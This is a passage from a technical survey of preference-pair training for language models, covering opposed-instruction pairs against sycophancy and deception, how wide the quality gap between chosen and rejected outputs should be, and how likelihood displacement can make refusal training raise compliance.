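The distinction matters if a developer trains an agent on users' corrections. Suppose a user watches the agent reread the form three times and takes over when it is about to set the priority to Low. The correction gives a clean pair at the priority menu. It doesn't show whether the rereading had already annoyed the user, so marking those earlier steps as rejected would need other evidence. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to train the robot, so it is still unknown whether doing so would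 improve its behaviour or reduce corrections.

### One model under two opposed instructions

All of these methods need a mistake to correct. A developer can produce one on demand by giving the same model opposite instructions for the two outputs.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the clearest example. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, search the literature, propose a training method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes and check its scores on safety benchmarks. They worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief). The agents were not allowed to use training data from stronger models, which is a good reason to have the target model write both outputs in each pair.

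Each agent had to describe its method before training. One such description, "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO", deals with sycophancy:

1. Take a question from an open collection of instructions and let the target model, Qwen3.5-2B, answer it.
2. Add a standard reply from the user that challenges the answer, such as "Are you sure? I think it is ..."
3. Have the same model continue the conversation under a system prompt to hold its position, and again under a system prompt to concede.
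4. Train with DPO on the two continuations, with the holding one as the chosen output. The context contains only the question, the first answer and the challenge.

A user might ask for the capital of Australia, get the answer Canberra, and then suggest Sydney. One continuation defends Canberra and the other agrees that it is Sydney. Both follow the same first answer, so training does not directly target that answer. This suits the method, which aims to change how the model responds to pushback without changing the answers it gives when nobody pushes back.

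The description also includes a reason for using a preference loss. DPO directly lowers the probability of giving in, whereas imitation only gives the model good replies to copy. Chen and colleagues include the description as an example of the format and report no results for it, so this is only an argument.

The backtracking pairs help expose a gap in the recipe. The model is supposed to hold a stance consistent with the evidence, but the data procedure doesn't check that its first answer was right. If the model says Australia's capital is Sydney and the user suggests Canberra, the chosen output defends Sydney. Even if the data were filtered for correct first answers, every chosen output would resist the user, and the model could learn to be stubborn. The remedy is to add conversations in which the model was wrong and the user is right, with conceding as the chosen output.

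The winning method for deception uses the same logic, but with imitation instead of preference pairs. It inserts a statement into a passage and trains the model to continue the passage. If the statement is false, the target output corrects it, and if it is true, the target output continues from it. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so a model that always contradicted the statement would be wrong on half of them. The method closed 82% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, but it combined six kinds of training data, so the gain can't all be attributed to this design.

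The study's 1,601 proposed methods used preference optimization much more for some problems than for others. For power seeking, 95% used it, mostly as DPO. For sycophancy, 98% instead trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers, so the counterfactual-rebuttal recipe is unusual. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization once it scored better. That switch is better evidence than the percentages, because the agents tended to converge on whatever method dominated the literature.

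Chen and colleagues also restricted a run's training objective or its data and concluded that the objective was what mattered. CLAIR's results suggest that both matter. On the same revised drafts, changing the loss from DPO to APO-zero raised the best gain from 0.55 to 7.65 points. With APO-zero, replacing the revisions with answers written from scratch changed that gain to a drop of 1.70 points.

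The study's best human proposal for reducing deception has the model answer under a short honesty instruction, then removes the instruction and trains the model to give the same answer under pressure. The proposal uses the model's dishonest answers to help select prompts, but leaves them out of the loss because of the risk of likelihood displacement.

The best methods in the study improved on the untrained model in all ten held-out tests, but scores for following exact instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Each drop was within its confidence interval, so none is conclusive alone, but drops in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance.

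### Learning to err before repairing

If a model is rewarded for correcting itself, it might learn to make the mistake first. Whether this can happen depends on which outputs in the pair contain the mistake. In CLAIR and PACE, the chosen output replaces the draft, so training on the pair doesn't reward the error. In the backtracking pair $u_1 R s \succ u_1 u_2$, both outputs contain the unsafe start, so it cancels from the DPO loss and training doesn't directly encourage or discourage it.

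Supervised fine-tuning on the whole text $u_1 R s$, however, would teach the model to write the unsafe start $u_1$. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the supervised loss only on the marker $R$ and the safe answer $s$.

An indirect effect through the shared parameters is still possible. The overall failure rate can hide it, as some invented figures for the form show:

| | Sets Low at first (%) | Corrects it (%) | Submits Low (%) |
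|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Better repairs | 40 | 90 | 4 |
| Better repairs, worse first attempts | 60 | 90 | 6 |
| Better first attempts | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Both better | 10 | 90 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent makes the mistake 50% more often than before training, yet it submits the wrong priority far less often. A developer who looked only at submitted forms would call that a success. Making a mistake and then correcting it may be harmless in chat, because the software can delete the abandoned text, but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. It is therefore worth measuring first attempts separately, and training on both reflection pairs and pairs built at the mistake itself, as Xue and colleagues do.

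After DPO, the backtracking Llama model reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the ordinary model answered only 5.2% of them unsafely. This could mean the backtracking model had learned to start badly, but Zhang and colleagues attribute at least some of the resets to false positives, in which the model abandons a safe start. Another of their tests supports this explanation. When they strongly penalized the reset marker, the rate of unsafe answers about doubled, to roughly 3%, which was still below the ordinary model's rate. If training had made the model's first attempts worse, suppressing the resets should have caused a larger increase, unless many resets survived the penalty.

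The false positives also slow generation. On harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first usable word, and throughput fell by about 12%. A mild penalty on the marker removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

### Traces of the hidden instruction

Opposite instructions change more than the behaviour they specify. A model told to hold its position may open with "I stand by my answer", and one told to concede may apologize. The chosen and rejected outputs then differ in this wording as well as in stance.

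The formula from Pan and colleagues for the ideal result of DPO gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Its independence assumption fits better here than it does for corrections, since the model writes each continuation without seeing the other. If $i_+$ is the instruction to hold and $i_-$ the instruction to concede, and if the developer keeps every pair, the formula becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x, i_{+})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x, i_{-})}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

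The counterfactual-rebuttal recipe sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. Suppose that the model has only three possible replies to the user's challenge, with these invented probabilities:

| | "I stand by my answer" | Plain restatement of the answer | "You're right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Instructed to hold | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Instructed to concede | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
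| Ideal result of DPO | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Training removes the concession, as intended, but it also raises the stock phrase's share from 2% to 71%, more than twice its share under the instruction itself. This happens because the stock phrase is six times as common under one instruction as under the other, while the plain restatement is only four times as common. A short training run like the one in the recipe would stop far short of this idealized result but push in the same direction.

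The opposite error is also possible. If apologies mark most of the conceding continuations, the model can reduce the loss by apologizing less and still switch to the user's answer. The recipe doesn't test for either effect.

A developer can reduce the problem by wording each instruction in several ways, so that no single phrase is tied to the chosen or rejected side, and by asking for the same length and tone in both. Reading the continuations before training also helps, because a small model may ignore its instruction and concede in both outputs. To check for remaining differences in style, the developer could blank out the substantive answer in each continuation and ask a judge which instruction produced it. If the judge is right almost every time, DPO can probably learn the same cues.

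## How large the difference should be

Developers can usually generate more candidate pairs than they need, and some pairs differ much more than others. A common method is to score several answers to the same prompt with a reward model, then pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the widest quality gap available. CLAIR's minimal revisions and the DCRM measure instead favour outputs that differ in little besides what the developer cares about. Pan and colleagues cite two papers in which wider gaps helped DPO and two in which moderate gaps did better.

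### Gaps that are too small or too extreme

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, ran the most systematic test of gap size. For each prompt, they sampled 200 answers from the model they would train, scored them with a reward model, and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven answers allow 21 pairings, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each.

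In most cases the best pairing was $\mu+2\sigma$ over $\mu-2\sigma$. The table shows a repeat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 answers per prompt. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the untrained model scored 23.8%. (A second table in the paper lists 16.6%, apparently copied from another model's row.)

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
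|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

Pairs with small gaps did badly, although even the worst pairing improved on the untrained model. Scores vary fairly little in the middle of the table. In the right-hand column, moving the rejected answer from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean halves the gap and lowers the score by about four points. In the left-hand column, the same move lowers it by one. With 805 test questions, a difference of a point or two may be noise, so the results are stronger evidence against both extremes than for two standard deviations in particular.

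Moving the rejected answer from $\mu-2\sigma$ down to the lowest score widened the gap but lost 7 and 11 points. In the 200-answer experiment, training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked, which they interpreted as overfitting to outliers. In a supporting calculation, they put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and found that a very wide gap leaves almost no gradient. But the DPO loss uses implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, so the calculation doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the worst of 400 answers is often obviously broken, and the model gains little from learning to avoid text it would rarely write.

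For smaller samples, they recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random answers to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but judging by the table, the discrepancy hardly matters.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, also found that the smallest gap gave the worst results. Their conversations begin with a system prompt that sets several constraints, such as a word limit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes five answers at each turn, and GPT-4o-mini judges every answer on every constraint. The gap is the number of constraints on which two answers get different verdicts, not a difference between scores. They trained on 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes and tested the models on SysBench and Multi-IF, two benchmarks of multi-turn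 instruction following. The Multi-IF column averages the three turns.

| Training pairs | SysBench, constraints satisfied (%) | SysBench, instructions fully satisfied (%) | Multi-IF, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 55.9 | 66.6 |
| Gap of 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Gap of 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Gap of 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

On SysBench, a gap of 1 gave most of the gain, and a gap of 2 did about as well as a gap of 3 or more. On Multi-IF, the widest gap did slightly better than the others.

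Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to errors by the judge. If one measured difference in ten is a mistake and mistakes are independent, a tenth of the pairs with a gap of 1 don't really differ, compared with one in a thousand of those with a gap of 3. This explanation is plausible, but the method's loss also requires a larger margin for pairs with a larger gap, so gap size may not be the only thing that changed between the runs.

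### Better chosen outputs or worse rejected ones

A developer can widen a gap by improving the chosen output or by picking a worse rejected one. To compare the two, Pan and colleagues collected five answers of varying quality for each prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations, averaging three runs. On the larger of their two prompt sets, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected answer was always the worst and the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best. It rose only from 33.6% to 36.5% when the chosen answer was always the best and the rejected answer dropped from second-best to worst.

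In six further datasets they varied the reward model's score for the chosen answer and the gap separately:

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate rises mainly with the quality of the chosen answers, shown in the first column. When the chosen answers are identical, a wider gap adds only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. When the gap is similar, better chosen answers add 8.7 points (from 24.3% to 33.0%) in one case and 7.1 (from 21.3% to 28.4%) in the other. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they always rejected the lowest-scoring of five answers and took the chosen answer from increasingly large samples. All four models improved as the sample grew from 5 to 200 answers,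 apart from one slight drop.

These results don't contradict the poor scores for small gaps in the earlier table. Pan and colleagues' narrowest gaps may correspond to the middle of that table, where scores change little. The two studies used different reward models, though, so their gap sizes aren't directly comparable.

The theorem on the ideal result of DPO, which reweights outputs by the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ of the chosen to the rejected distribution, helps explain why the two sides of a pair count differently. Its proof assumes independent draws but not the Bradley–Terry model. To see why, imagine an observer who sees outputs $a$ and $b$ and knows only that one is chosen and the other rejected. Because the draws are independent, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

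$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \exp\big(s(a)-s(b)\big), \qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}.$$

These odds have the Bradley–Terry form, with $s$ as the reward. DPO models their logarithm as $\beta$ times the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios, so at the optimum $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $s$ plus a constant, as the theorem states.

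Pan and colleagues infer that the rejected outputs often matter little. If two sets of rejected outputs differ only in how often they include things that are rare among the chosen ones, the ideal model avoids those things with either set. The form example shows the extent to which this is true. Its probabilities are invented, and $\beta$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Sets High | Sets Low | Closes the page |
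|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Chosen outputs | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rejected outputs, mostly Low | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ideal result | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rejected outputs, mostly closing the page | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ideal result | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

High wins in both cases, as expected. The second set of pairs has the wider quality gap because closing the page is a worse mistake than setting Low. But it leaves the agent setting Low one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred for the first set. Choosing the worst possible rejected output can therefore weaken training against the mistake the agent usually makes.

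Pan and colleagues also treat the quality of the chosen outputs as a ceiling on what DPO can achieve. This follows from the formula when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the reference model, because $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ then cancel and leave $\pi_w$. In other cases a model can end up better than its chosen outputs. Suppose the reference model sets High 60% of the time, the chosen outputs 40%, and the rejected outputs 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $0.6 \times 0.4/0.2 = 1.2$ for High and $0.4 \times 0.6/0.8 = 0.3$ for Low, so the trained model sets High 80% of the time.

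In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematical solutions from two weak models. The chosen output always came from s1-7B and the rejected one from the smaller s1-3B, with no check of the answers. Imitating the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron-8B worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, labelled by an answer checker. So a good chosen output helps, but a consistent difference in the right direction can be enough to improve a model.

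### What the gap consists of

An overall score doesn't show why one output is better. Lee, Zhou and colleagues therefore had a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities: whether it uses the facts given in the problem, whether the plan is sensible, whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence), whether the calculations are right, and whether it avoids digression.

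In one experiment, the rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, while the chosen ones came from increasingly capable models, up to Nemotron-49B. The gap between them in step coherence grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, and the other four gaps widened too. Nemotron-8B's scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly depended on which model wrote the chosen solutions, but its scores in science and programming rose steadily as that model became more capable. Because all five gaps grew together, the experiment can't show which of them produced the gain.

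A second experiment started from 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B solutions and kept those with the largest gap in one quality at a time. On hard mathematics problems, training on the full set brought Nemotron-8B to 60%, and training on the subsets of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that. Training on as few as 1,000 pairs gained up to 2.3 points over the untrained model. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently. Most of the 16,500 pairs were unnecessary, but 5,000 pairs chosen at random might have done as well as the selected ones.

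Whether the final answer was correct made little difference. Lee, Zhou and colleagues took Nemotron-4B's solutions to one set of 3,500 problems and built pairs in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. Training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. The weakest combination, in which both solutions were incorrect, raised it to 71.9%. The model improved even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. They conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. But since these reversed pairs also helped, some of the gain may not come from the contrast between the two outputs at all, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

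A single score can also hide ways in which the rejected answer is better. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one answer satisfies constraints A to D out of six, and another satisfies D to F. The first wins by one point, although the answers differ on five constraints, and training on the pair rewards breaking E and F. Their method edits the instruction rather than the answers, replacing each constraint that the chosen answer broke with its opposite, such as "fewer than 200 words" with "at least 200 words". The chosen answer then satisfies every constraint, and all five differences favour it. With 5,000 pairs for each method, training on the edited pairs brought the share of fully satisfied SysBench instructions to 70.9%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary DPO.

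Another way to avoid mixed signals is to train on one kind of difference at a time. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, had a model solve each of 450 mathematics problems using eight prompts that each asked for a different strategy, such as working backwards. A judge model scored the solutions from 0 to 1. The first round of DPO used coarse pairs, which set the best strategy's solution against each of the other seven. The second round was meant to use fine pairs, in which both solutions follow the same strategy but one carries it out better, often because the model had repaired that solution. DeepSeek-R1 8B's score on the DeepMath benchmark rose from 64.2% to 66.1% after the first round and 69.8% after the second.

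"Coarse" and "fine" describe what differs, not the size of the gap. The average gap was 0.214 in the first round and 0.244 in the second, according to the paper's dataset tables. The two rounds were also less distinct than the description suggests. About 74% of the second-round pairs contain two unrepaired solutions, and the model wrote only one such solution per strategy, so those pairs must compare different strategies. The second round also added repaired solutions and further training, either of which could explain its larger gain. Showing that the order matters would require running the same two rounds in reverse.

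### A wide gap in one respect only

The advice to maximize the gap and the advice to keep the difference small are compatible if the first applies to the wanted behaviour and the second to everything else. Setting High and setting Low in otherwise identical steps would be close to ideal.

Huang and colleagues' results fit this well. More differences in the wanted direction helped, and so did removing differences in the opposite direction. Selecting pairs by DCRM also worked better than selecting them by small distance alone. Xiao and colleagues' results fit only if the lowest-scoring answers are unusual in ways that have little to do with quality, which they did not measure.

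The pairs in *Decomposing the Delta* are harder to reconcile with the idea. A solution from s1-32B and one from s1-3B probably differ in length, style and method as well as in quality, yet these pairs improved the model, so irrelevant differences don't always prevent learning. Those differences might still have changed the model's style, which a mathematics benchmark wouldn't detect because it checks only the final answer. A consistent difference between two source models is itself a risk. CLAIR's results are also mixed, since its minimal revisions did better with one loss but not with plain DPO.

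The idea also leaves out the quality of the chosen output, which had the largest effect in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Two outputs can differ sharply in the desired behaviour even if the chosen one is poor in other ways.

None of the five studies varied the wanted and unwanted differences independently. An experiment could do this by keeping the chosen output fixed, so that its quality can't affect the comparison, and changing only the rejected one. If the user asked for High, the rejected step could set either Medium (a small error) or Low (a large one), and its explanation could either match the chosen step's wording or be completely different. Training on each of the four combinations would show whether the two kinds of difference matter separately. Until then, making the wanted difference large and the unwanted one small is a reasonable working rule that most of the evidence supports,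 but it isn't established.

### From independent answers to same-trajectory pairs

Xiao, Pan and Lee, Zhou and their colleagues used complete answers that models had written independently. Mohsin and colleagues mostly did too, but added some repaired solutions. The answers in Huang and colleagues' experiment come closest to same-trajectory pairs because both answers in a pair follow the same conversation, although the method then edits the instruction in that conversation.

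The rule of two standard deviations doesn't work for a single decision. Suppose an agent samples many actions at the priority menu, a third of them High with a score of 1 and the rest Low with a score of 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so $\mu+2\sigma$ is 1.28 and $\mu-2\sigma$ is −0.61. No action has either score. A developer can only take one output from each group, so the gap is always 1.

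The finding about small gaps needs a similar adjustment. High and Low differ on one constraint, the smallest gap in Huang and colleagues' count. If that gap gave the worst results because of judge errors, it should do little harm when a program can reliably check the field. It is still a concern when a language model has to judge, for example, whether one search query is slightly better than another.

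Pan and colleagues' conclusion that rejected outputs matter little probably carries over only in part. In one of their experiments, the chosen answers stayed fixed while the rejected ones were fresh samples from the model in training. The result was close to plain imitation of the chosen answers, with win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. Their theory explains why. With a small $\beta$, every pair has a weight near one half, and pushing down random samples from the model has no average effect, because

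$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0.$$

In a branch or correction pair, the rejected output also comes from the model, but it is in the pair because it was a mistake. Since the samples are no longer random, the downward push doesn't cancel out. This may be why Rao and colleagues got much worse results when they imitated corrected solutions without the failed ones.

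Mohsin and colleagues tested pairs with a shared beginning, using Step-DPO as a comparison. On DeepMath, Step-DPO raised DeepSeek-R1 8B from 64.2% to 66.8%. Two rounds of their own method reached 69.8%, and training with both methods reached 71.9%. The comparison favours their method because it drew on eight strategies and repaired solutions, while the Step-DPO pairs came from a single step-by-step solution to each problem. But it still illustrates that two outputs that diverge late in a solution can't teach the model to pick a better strategy at the start, however clearly they differ. If an agent opened the wrong form on its first step, the pair has to branch there, because even a perfect contrast at the priority menu would only teach it to fill in the wrong form correctly.

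## When similar outputs make the chosen one less likely

Training on a pair can lower the probability of the chosen output even when the label is right and the pair branches at the right step. In this effect, called likelihood displacement, the margin between the two outputs grows because the rejected one loses probability faster, and other outputs gain what both lose. The harm depends on which outputs gain. When the chosen and rejected outputs are nearly alike, an output with the opposite meaning can gain the most.

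### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes, each a single token, and a negative answer is correct. A developer marks No as chosen and Never as rejected, perhaps because Never sounds too strong. Before each token, the model turns the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every token also has a list of numbers, called its output vector. A token's raw score is the product of the hidden state and its output vector, plus a constant. To keep the arithmetic simple, each list here has one number, and training changes only the hidden state.

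| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change in raw score if the hidden state moves by −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Probability after | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

No and Never mean similar things, so their output vectors, 1 and 2, have the same sign. No's raw score minus Never's changes by 1 − 2 = −1 times the movement of the hidden state, so DPO can widen the margin only by lowering the hidden state. Lowering it by 0.5 raises the margin to 0.5 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.668. But No becomes less likely, and Yes, which wasn't in the pair, becomes the most likely answer. The share of correct answers drops from 70% to 43%.

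In the earlier example with High and Low, training raised one raw score and lowered the other without changing the rest. It can't do that here because all three scores depend on the same hidden state. Training a real model also adjusts its output vectors, which favours the chosen token. In this example, that adjustment would raise No's log-probability at a rate of 0.7 times the square of the hidden state, while the change in the hidden state lowers it at a rate of 0.4. No's log-probability would then start to fall only if the hidden state were between about −0.76 and 0.76.

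### What decides which outputs gain

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when this happens in general. The analysis treats the hidden states as parameters that training can change directly, and it describes the change at a single instant, not over a whole run. When each output is a single token, the chosen token's probability is more likely to fall if its output vector points in a similar direction to the rejected token's. Other high-probability tokens can also push it down if their output vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors.

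That difference also determines which tokens gain probability. Let $\mathbf{u}_c$ and $\mathbf{u}_r$ be the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Apart from a term that is the same for all other tokens, the log-probability of another token $z$ rises in proportion to $\langle \mathbf{u}_z, \mathbf{u}_c - \mathbf{u}_r\rangle$. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes".

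For longer outputs, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} \mathbf{v}^{c}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} \mathbf{v}^{r}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} \mathbf{v}^{c}_{k} \Big\|^{2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}^{c}_{k}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen output, and $\mathbf{v}^{r}_{k'}$ is the corresponding state for the $k'$-th token of the rejected output. A high score means the model represents the two outputs similarly. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

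To test the measure, they ranked the pairs in two common preference datasets by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the higher a subset's CHES, the more the likelihood of its chosen outputs fell. In low-scoring subsets, the chosen outputs became more likely. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement.

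CHES depends heavily on length because hidden states from different outputs nearly always have a positive inner product. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a chosen output of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 30 would score 300 − 100 = 200. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 300 − 900 = −600. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a version that averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

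### No against Never in real models

Razin and colleagues also ran the one-token example on real models. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model has to indicate in one token whether it agrees. After supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Pair | Before | After | Notable gains, same meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
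|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other forms of Yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | another form of No | Yes, in several forms |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | other forms of Yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | other forms of No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other forms of Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | other forms of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

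The chosen token's probability fell in every case, even with Yes over No, where the two tokens have opposite meanings. Making the pair behaviourally distinct didn't prevent displacement here, but it did change where the probability went. With Yes over No, it went to variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which are separate tokens but give the user the same answer. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the harm, since Llama's largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless in this sense, while its smaller fall with Sure over Yes was not.

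The worked example behaves the same way if Yes is the rejected answer. DPO then raises the hidden state, and the probability of No rises to 0.54 before it starts to fall. After that, probability shifts to Never, which is also correct.

### Refusal training that taught compliance

The more worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were chosen over non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The training was meant only to make the models refuse more often.

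| | Refusals before DPO (%) | Refusals after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. These pairs match the third of the earlier test cases, where the outputs differ in wording but not in behaviour. DPO lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and answers that complied with the request became more likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the way the reward model ranked refusals wasn't the cause.

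Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES. Training on these pairs prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Scores tended to be low for pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer and high for pairs with two answers of the same kind.

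Having the judge assess each answer separately, as in the earlier check, would probably give much of this benefit without CHES, although it would discard more than 70% of the data here. CHES is more useful where no clear rule exists. Razin and colleagues don't claim that harmful displacement always occurs, since DPO often works well. They leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following.

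### Gradient entanglement

The probabilities of the two outputs often move together because one update changes both. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small DPO step changes them by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big),$$

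where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size. Both probabilities fall when

$$\|g_c\|^2 < \langle g_c, g_r\rangle < \|g_r\|^2.$$

In the worked example, $g_c$ is 0.4 and $g_r$ is 1.4, so the three quantities are 0.16, 0.56 and 1.96, and No and Never must both become less likely. Both outputs become less likely only if their gradients point in similar directions and the rejected output's gradient is larger, as Yuan and colleagues often found it to be. If the chosen output's gradient is larger, both can become more likely, which is a problem if the goal was to get rid of the rejected one. On a dataset of summaries, both became less likely for Llama-3 8B, while both became more likely overall for Mistral 7B.

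Shared text after the split makes the problem worse, and the longer that text is, the more the chosen output's probability falls. In the form example, where both outputs end by clicking Submit, suppose the model gives Submit a probability of 0.9 after High and 0.8 after Low. DPO pushes the first Submit up with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second down with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Because the model represents the two positions in nearly the same way, the downward push mostly outweighs the upward one, and Submit becomes less likely even after High. Under simplified assumptions, Yuan and colleagues prove that the token where the outputs differ gains probability and the identical tokens after it lose some.

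Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the outputs were the single tokens "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The inequality above doesn't fully explain this result, because the longer chosen outputs became less likely even though the inequality did not hold for them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for small steps may be too loose.

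A check on whole outputs can miss some of the damage. Fodeh and colleagues use the term preferred-token erosion for when individual correct tokens become less likely even though the margin for the whole output improves. Suppose the probability of a label in a chosen JSON record falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which lowers its log-probability by 0.41, while the log-probability of the brackets and field names rises by 0.60 in total. The chosen output is now more likely overall, but the model is also more likely to get the label wrong. Fodeh and colleagues' pairs seem especially prone to this because long identical stretches often follow the altered label or record. Cutting both outputs off at the decision removes these stretches, so it helps against both token erosion and gradient dilution.

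### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

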